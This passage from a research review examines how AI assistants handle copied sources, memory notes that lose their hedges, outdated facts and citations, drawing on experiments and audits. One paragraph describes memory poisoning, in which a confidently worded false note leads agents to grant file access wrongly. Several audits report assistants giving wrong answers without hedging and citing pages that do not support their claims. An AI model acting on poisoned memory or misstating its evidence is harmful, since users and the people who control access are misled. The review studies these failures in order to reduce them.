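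In the main handover experiment, Opus read the pages and wrote a summary and a verdict for each claim. Four cheaper models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) then wrote the answers, seeing only the summaries and verdicts. They presented all 384 controls as established and none of the 400 weak claims. The results were the same whether they received the unaltered verdict as a data field or as a fixed sentence. When Opus instead explained the evidence in its own words, the four models still presented no weak claims as established, but they presented only 344 of the controls that way, because Opus's summaries sometimes added further caveats.

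These perfect scores show that the answering models follow the verdict, whether or not it is correct. Jiao and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and it wrongly classified 41 weak claims as independently supported. The answering models presented the claim as established in 159 of the 164 cases with these wrong verdicts, and in none of the 236 cases with a correct verdict.

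A developer has to test the judge on well-supported claims as well as weak ones. Mistral-7B gave the right verdict on all 100 weak claims but on only 1 of the 96 well-supported claims. Nine models, including the inexpensive GPT-5-mini, made no mistakes on either set. GPT-5-mini also presented none of the weak claims as established when it answered directly, so for a single question it would be simpler to let it answer. A separate verdict is more useful when several models will reuse the same research, or when someone wants to audit the judgment.

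The original verdicts had no option for one sound source that other pages repeat, which must be common. Jiao and colleagues have added the number of independent sources to the record, but they tested the handover with one claim at a time, not with long reports.

### Rules for counting, and models that can count

The handover results are good evidence for one explicit rule, that an answer should not present a claim as established if its sources share a weak origin. The answering models almost always followed this rule. But the rule depends on how the pages relate to one another, which the source class doesn't record.

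Simpler rules about copying can do harm. One common rule tells the model to count each source only once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested this rule in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, using problems with an exact answer. Two sources each issued three reports, each with a 65% chance of being right. The reports from one source could be independent, identical, or partly dependent, as when three journalists attend the same press conference and each makes some mistakes of their own.

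If a claim starts at even odds, three agreeing reports from one source justify 86% confidence in it when their errors are independent and 65% when they are copies. The reports justify 74% and 69% at the two levels of partial dependence that Shao and colleagues used. Counting the source once gives 65% in every case, which is right only when the reports are exact copies.

Without the rule, Claude Opus 5.5's answers were within 0.001 of the exact probability on all but two of the 2,976 problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol's on all but one. Both followed the rule perfectly when given it, and their expected Brier scores worsened by 0.044 where the reports were independent. Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to give repeated reports too much weight. The rule worsened its score by 0.030 when the reports were independent and improved it by 0.030 when they were copies.

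GPT-6 Luna benefited from the instruction even though it rarely gave the answer that the rule required. Its score on independent reports improved by 0.014, because it had previously given them too little weight. A gentler instruction, which warned against both overcounting and undercounting, did almost no harm and little good. Shao and colleagues recommend testing the instruction before adopting it, by comparing a model's Brier score with and without it on labelled examples.

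These results favour learned judgment in strong models, but the prompts stated exactly how reliable the reports were and how strongly they depended on each other. Web pages don't come with those numbers. The experiment shows that strong models can do the arithmetic when given the numbers, but not that they can estimate them.

Training can teach small models part of this skill. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini on reports marked as either relaying an earlier observation or adding a new one. In one version, which learned only from the correct probabilities, eight relayed reports that added no evidence moved Qwen's log-odds by an average of 1.01, enough to raise a probability of 80% to 92% or lower it to 59%.

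A second version also learned from matched sets of reports to keep its answer the same after a relay and to change it by the right amount after a new observation. After a relay, its log-odds moved by only 0.09. The typical error in its response to new evidence also fell, from 0.68 to 0.40, so it hadn't learned to ignore everything. The results for Phi-4-mini were similar. Huang and colleagues always gave the models a correct account of each report's origin, and measured the models' preference between "yes" and "no" instead of a confidence stated in words or numbers.

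Rules, trained judgment and a separate judge all depend on knowing which pages copied which. Every page in LaunderBench lists its sources, but many real pages don't. Software can look for similar text instead, and Metales and colleagues' detector linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals. In a simulated news stream, showing the judging model only one report from each group of detected copies reduced its acceptance of copied falsehoods by 10 to 24 percentage points and its acceptance of true claims by at most 4.2 points.

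However, the detector found none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded. A second method, which checks whether an article contains any new names or figures, caught 91% of them. But it caught only 17% of the articles that different outlets had based on the same agency story, interview or press release, probably because journalists usually add their own details. The articles it missed would still be counted as independent confirmation.

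### Notes that lose their doubt

An assistant can also lose track of where a claim came from between conversations. Memory software such as mem0 and LangMem has a language model rewrite conversations as short, self-contained facts, which the assistant retrieves later. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) examines how this rewriting affects remarks that were originally uncertain.

The clearest example comes from a third product, Zep. Given a rumour that someone had been promoted to administrator, it recorded the promotion as fact for 11 of 12 people. When a claim was attributed to a particular speaker, Zep dropped the attribution in all 12 cases. But it never turned a claim containing "probably" into a flat statement.

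mem0 and LangMem turned all five of Kwon's test remarks about a promotion into confident facts. This is weaker evidence of lost doubt than Kwon suggests, because the remarks were casual but not really hedged. One of them began "Just confirming Alice now has admin access".

Agents act on their notes, so the wording matters. In Kwon's main test, an agent decided whether Alice could open various files. Her true clearance was "viewer", the lowest level, but the agent's note listed her as an administrator. The table shows the range of results across five models.

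| Wording of the false note | Requests wrongly granted |
|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% |
| The same, according to a user | 47–81% |
| The same, according to the system of record | 81% |
| Alice is reportedly an admin | 68–81% |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0–40% |
| Alice is recorded as admin, but nobody verified it | 0–1% |

The 81% figure reflects the mix of requests, and at that level the models granted access to everything an administrator could have opened. An official record deserves more trust than a user's word, but only Claude Haiku 4.5 treated them differently. The word "reportedly" had almost no effect, although GPT-5.4, a stronger model, wrongly granted only 5% of requests across three wordings that signalled hearsay. Anyone who can write to an assistant's memory could exploit this weakness by storing a confidently worded falsehood.

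Writing the source into the note would therefore do little by itself to make these models more careful. Software outside the model could still apply a lower confidence cap to notes based on users' remarks, but only if the memory keeps the source with each note. Once "a user thinks Alice is an admin" becomes "Alice is an admin", the software can't tell which cap to apply.

Kwon also tried telling the memory software to preserve hedges and attributions. For notes based on hearsay, wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent referred 70% of requests to someone else, up from 35%. It still acted normally on facts that people had stated confidently. The instruction is therefore an easy improvement, though the software still dropped some hedges.

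### Notes that have gone out of date

Preserving hedges doesn't help when a remark was confident and true at the time but later became false. Kwon wrote conversations in which a person mentioned early on that Alice was an administrator, then moved on to other subjects. She later lost that clearance. If the same conversation mentioned the change, mem0 and LangMem both updated their notes, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. If the conversation didn't mention it, both kept the old fact, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0's notes and 12 of 16 with LangMem's.

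The test covered only four conversations of each kind and one deciding model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the mechanism is plausible. mem0's note dated the promotion to "around June 19, 2026", while LangMem's used "last week", which becomes false within days. Neither note included the date when anyone had last checked Alice's clearance. That date would help a calibrator as much here as it would for a web page.

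Kwon tried two warnings on notes about clearance. One was a tag marking the note as unverified, and its effect varied greatly between models.

| Model | Wrong note: requests wrongly granted | Correct note: requests needlessly referred |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 0% |

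Without the tag, every model wrongly granted 77% of requests when the note was wrong and referred none when it was correct. The tag did not reduce how often GPT-4o-mini or Qwen acted on wrong notes. It made the Claude models more careful, but they also referred many requests that they could have decided correctly. No model could have done much better, since the tag was the same on correct and wrong notes.

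The other warning told the agent not to trust the note and to refer any decision that depended on it. All five models then stopped granting requests wrongly, but they also referred every request when the note was correct.

Whether such caution is worthwhile depends on how often notes are wrong. If 5 in 100 notes are wrong and each note leads to one request, the tag would prevent about 3 wrong grants by Sonnet and cause about 40 needless referrals. The instruction not to trust notes would prevent about 4 wrong grants and cause 95 needless referrals. That many referrals might be acceptable for a payroll system, but would make most assistants useless.

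A second source worked much better. Kwon gave three of the models a staff directory with Alice's true clearance, and they decided every request correctly without referring any, even when nothing warned them about the note. But the directory was always right, and the models could have ignored the note and still answered correctly, so the test doesn't show how well a model weighs two imperfect sources. As with other copied claims, the directory's agreement with the note would have confirmed nothing if someone had filled it in from the same old remark.

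### How often the problem arises

The test designers chose how often the problem arose, as with the planted tool errors, so the percentages don't measure how often assistants are misled in real use.

Copying is common. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found near-copies from other outlets for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the sample omitted most of the original collection and the detector misses reworded articles. Most of the copies they examined were agency stories or articles shared between newspapers with the same owner. A reprint of an accurate story is also accurate, so the 18.9% figure doesn't measure errors. News sites may also differ from the pages that assistants usually retrieve.

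Jiao and colleagues also collected 20 real cases in which an unsupported claim had spread from page to page, such as the hoax that Alan MacMasters invented the electric toaster. Given only the repeated claims, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 as established and Claude Opus presented 1. Adding one page that explained the claim's origin reduced these numbers to 1 and 0. Opus sometimes recalled that a claim had been debunked, which it couldn't do with a new falsehood. The cases confirm that the failure occurs with real pages, but the researchers picked them because the circular reporting was already documented.

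An assistant's developer could estimate how often agreeing pages repeat a single source by taking a random sample of answers that cite several such pages and tracing each claim to its origin. The developer could also check a random sample of stored notes against current records to estimate how many are no longer true.

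## Audits of deployed assistants and experiments with their readers

In audits, researchers ask widely used assistants realistic questions and compare the replies with known answers. This gives a better estimate of how often assistants mislead people than tests with planted errors do. Experiments with readers test whether a hedge or a citation helps people decide what to believe.

### Search tools that rarely admitted doubt

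In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools. Its researchers took excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the article in the first three results. They graded all 1,600 replies by hand and found over 60% wrong, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s "AI Search Has a Citation Problem". The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

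Few of the wrong replies carried a warning. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 replies, so at least 119 of its wrong replies carried no warning. It never declined to answer. Copilot was the exception, declining more questions than it answered. The links were often useless as well, and 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages.

The task was unusual, the researchers ran each query only once, and newer models have since replaced these products.

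The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a larger test of news answers with the BBC, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged replies from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the replies. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant ones in 31% of replies, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its replies, compared with under 25% for each of the others.

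These rates don't separate wrong answers that hedged from those that didn't. The EBU and BBC point out that some replies attributed a false claim to a publisher that had not made it, so naming a source didn't guarantee accuracy. The figures describe the assistants of 2025, which were already improving. On questions about BBC news, the share of replies with significant problems fell from 51% in a study published that February to 37% in this one, according to the security association ASIS.

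### Voting questions in 2026

The newest large audits cover the American midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) gives interim results from a study of seven chatbots and AI search services. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the consultancy Dewey Digital to collect 151,872 answers to common questions about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

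Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Gardner's announcement doesn't say who judged the answers or how many of the wrong ones were hedged. Answers in the full collection average about ten citations each, so most of the wrong ones probably cited at least one source.

McQue (2026) covered the study for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the study used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared the developer and web versions and found similar answers. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

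De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions and 5 leading ones for each of ten states, in English and Spanish, with web search on. For the ordinary questions, a language model compared each answer with a reference compiled from official sources, and seven analysts then graded the answer. Of the English answers to these questions, 12% were outdated or inaccurate and another 16% left out something a voter might need. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 64% of the time. Across all six models, the average share of accurate and complete answers was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish.

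The grading scheme puts hedged answers in the same category as ambiguous and incomplete ones. It therefore can't show how often a wrong answer came with a warning, and it counts a hedge on a correct answer as a possible defect.

Citations were a poor guide to accuracy in this audit. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did similarly well, although they cited very different numbers and kinds of sources. Meta's Muse Spark was inaccurate about as often when it cited Facebook or Instagram as when it didn't, so a stricter confidence cap for social media would not have singled out the wrong answers.

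Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Experts judged the answers, according to the newsletter Anchor Change, whose author was one of the experts.

Chatbots do better when the question contains a false claim. No model in de la Fuente and colleagues' audit endorsed more than 4% of the misleading claims put to it in English. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) also found chatbots did well on 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. Journalists and fact-checkers often debunk well-known falsehoods, but a county's registration deadline may appear on only one official page and change before the next election.

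Accuracy also changes within a year or so. States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT and Google's AI had become more accurate, but their answers were still incomplete and inconsistent. The study collected nearly 1,000 replies in two rounds, in 2025 and 2026, according to CyberScoop.

### Citations in long reports

Deep-research agents search the web many times and write long reports with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues built such an agent, ran it with 14 models on 130 research questions, and checked each citation in three ways. Software tested whether the link worked. A language model then judged whether the page was about the same subject as the claim, and whether it supported the specific facts. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the model's judgments by hand to calibrate the last check. The table shows results for six of the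 models.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Nearly all the links led to working pages on the right subject, so a reader who clicked them without checking the claims against the pages would miss most of the unsupported claims. Raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, which allowed more searching, lowered the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

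The method may overstate the failures. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, although the writer may have meant it only for the last one. A claim also fails if the cited page doesn't mention it, even if the claim is true. Systems have done better on other tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search supported their claims. In another benchmark the paper cites, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

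Onweller and colleagues' three checks also don't account for wording, so "the page suggests" and "the page proves" get the same result if both introduce the same unsupported fact.

### Where the error began

Audits can show that assistants make errors in realistic use, but they seldom show why. In one example from Bot Mutiny, Claude told voters in a Michigan district that registration deadlines were later than they really were. A grader who sees only the wrong deadlines can't tell whether Claude found an outdated page, misread a current one, or answered from memory.

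A few audits trace the causes of the errors they find. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) examined more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots wrote for addresses in every American county. It found that errors often came from cited websites that were wrong and seemed to have used AI to produce their content. In those cases the chatbot had reported its source correctly, so checking whether the page supported the claim would not have caught the error.

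In other cases the assistant may not have searched. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) recounts a test by *Wired* after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Some assistants gave wildly inaccurate answers, and one reply denied that the event had happened. An assistant that has a search tool but answers from memory would make this mistake. Its developer could check the search log to see whether it had searched, but outside auditors rarely have that log.

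The audits therefore can't supply separate limits for retrieval and memory, but the wide differences between products are another sign that one limit would not suit them all.

### What readers make of an answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's uncertainty reaches its readers. Each of 301 participants in the United States saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They never saw the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities. The table shows how well the readers' confidence and the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones when the model gave its usual explanations.

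| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models had useful information about which answers to doubt, but their explanations conveyed little of it. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

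In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. Readers' confidence rose clearly with each step from "not sure" to "sure". It also rose with length, although readers of long explanations were no better at spotting errors (AUROC 0.54, against 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the opening phrase). Adding several sentences about sources may therefore make an answer more convincing just by making it longer.

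Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings where the reader had happened to see the matching phrase. In these ratings, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they did not answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately themselves. A hedge is more useful to a reader who can look the answer up, whereas most of these readers lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer, and their accuracy stayed close to the model's.

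This is good evidence that people respond sensibly to hedging words, but the models are old and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The experiment also doesn't show how readers would respond to a number such as 70%. Jang and colleagues, whose system is described below, cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which people relied more on answers that sounded more confident, whether or not the answers were right.

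Citations affect trust too. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to pages that a web search had found for the answer, and others saw citations to pages chosen at random from earlier participants' questions.

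People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but more than answers with none. The effect was small, as the reported statistics imply that the number of citations explained about 0.7% of the variation in ratings. The analysis appears to treat each person's ten ratings as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

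Readers hovered over a citation, which revealed its address, for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). Trust was lower for the answers they checked, perhaps because they checked answers they already doubted. When they checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations.

The chatbot wrote its reply first, and the researchers then searched for matching pages, so even the relevant pages were not the basis of the answers. Claims from memory thus gained trust because they looked retrieved. A system that attaches links in this way could mislead its readers and cause software that assigns confidence limits by source to set the wrong limit.

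### Choosing a document for the reader's decision

A system can also calibrate confidence to the decision that a reader makes, which may be wrong even if the answer was accurate. CalibRAG, which Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced, does this when it selects a document:

1. A search returns 20 documents for the user's question.
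2. A trained forecaster reads the query with each document and estimates the chance that a user would decide correctly with an answer based on it.
3. The system keeps the document with the highest estimate. If that is below 50%, it can reword the query and search again.
4. A language model writes an answer from the chosen document, and the user sees the answer with the forecaster's estimate.

To train the forecaster, Jang and colleagues took factual questions with known answers and, for each question, wrote guidance from many different documents. A language model playing the user read each piece of guidance and answered ten times. If seven of the ten answers were right, the forecaster learned to predict 70% for that document. The researchers also varied how random the simulated user's choices were, to imitate more and less cautious people.

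The next table compares CalibRAG on HotpotQA with two other ways of choosing among the retrieved documents.

| Method | Right decisions | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity model | 35.0% | 0.477 | 0.607 | 0.477 |
| Language model ranks the documents | 38.5% | 0.248 | 0.606 | 0.297 |
| CalibRAG | 42.4% | 0.106 | 0.725 | 0.206 |

The first two methods were at an unfair disadvantage because Jang and colleagues treated the methods' ranking scores as probabilities, which they were not designed to be. A stronger baseline is to assign every decision a confidence of 42.4%, CalibRAG's overall accuracy. This would give a Brier score of 0.244, better than both methods but worse than CalibRAG. CalibRAG's forecaster had therefore learned something about individual documents that a single confidence cap for all retrieved evidence would discard. It also beat other trained confidence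 methods on medical questions, using a search engine that was not part of its training.

No people took part in these tests. A language model that answers more randomly is a crude stand-in for a hurried or adventurous person, and real readers may ignore the number. The forecaster also makes its estimate before the answer exists, so it can't detect that the model has misread the document in a particular case.

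### A lower number, a named source, or both

Lowering a model's stated confidence helps a reader only if it changes what they do. Suppose a voter can check an assistant's answer about their polling place in 2 minutes, and going to the wrong one would waste 40. Checking is worthwhile if the answer's true chance of being right is below 95%, because 2 minutes is 5% of 40.

Now suppose the assistant states 98% for every retrieved answer and a cap lowers this to 85%. The voter, who trusts the stated numbers, starts checking every answer. Each check takes 2 minutes. If an answer is 98% reliable, checking it saves 0.8 minutes on average, a net loss of 1.2 minutes. If it is only 70% reliable, checking saves 12 minutes on average, a net gain of 10. The cap therefore saves time overall if more than about 11% of the answers are only 70% reliable. A learned number that distinguished the two kinds of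 answer would let the voter check only the less reliable ones.

Routine hedging creates a lot of unnecessary checking when most hedged claims are true. In Cochinescu's test of a source table, 96.8% of the confident hedges were right, so a reader who checked them all would find one error in about 31. Readers might reasonably stop checking, and then the hedges would no longer protect them from the errors.

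Learned hedges also fall on many right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) notes that the AUROC of models' confidence on realistic factual questions is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. By its estimate, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to discard over half of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. If the model hedged instead of discarding, it would hedge at least 38 right answers and about 23 wrong ones out of every 100. A hedge would still be a better warning than if the model hedged all 100 answers, of which only 25 would be wrong.

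An assistant can say where its answer came from without understating its confidence. If it says "The county's page, dated 3 September, gives 5 October," the voter knows where to check and can use what they know about the county. If it says "I haven't looked this up," the obvious next step is to look it up. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every key claim to the specific evidence for it, which would make such checks much quicker.

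But stating the source isn't enough. Readers in Ding and colleagues' experiment checked fewer than one cited answer in ten and placed some trust even in random links. Before citing a page, an assistant should therefore verify that it supports the claim, and should show the relevant passage. Hedging words influence readers who never open the page, so hedges are worth adding when the assistant has a specific reason for doubt, such as an old date or two pages that disagree.

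It is probably better to show both a learned confidence estimate and a separate, specific account of the source. If the model lowers its confidence because a claim came from memory and then adds "from memory", a careful reader could discount the claim again for the same weakness. Neither reader experiment combined a confidence estimate with a source, so a developer should test the combination with users and measure how many errors they catch and how many correct answers they waste time checking.
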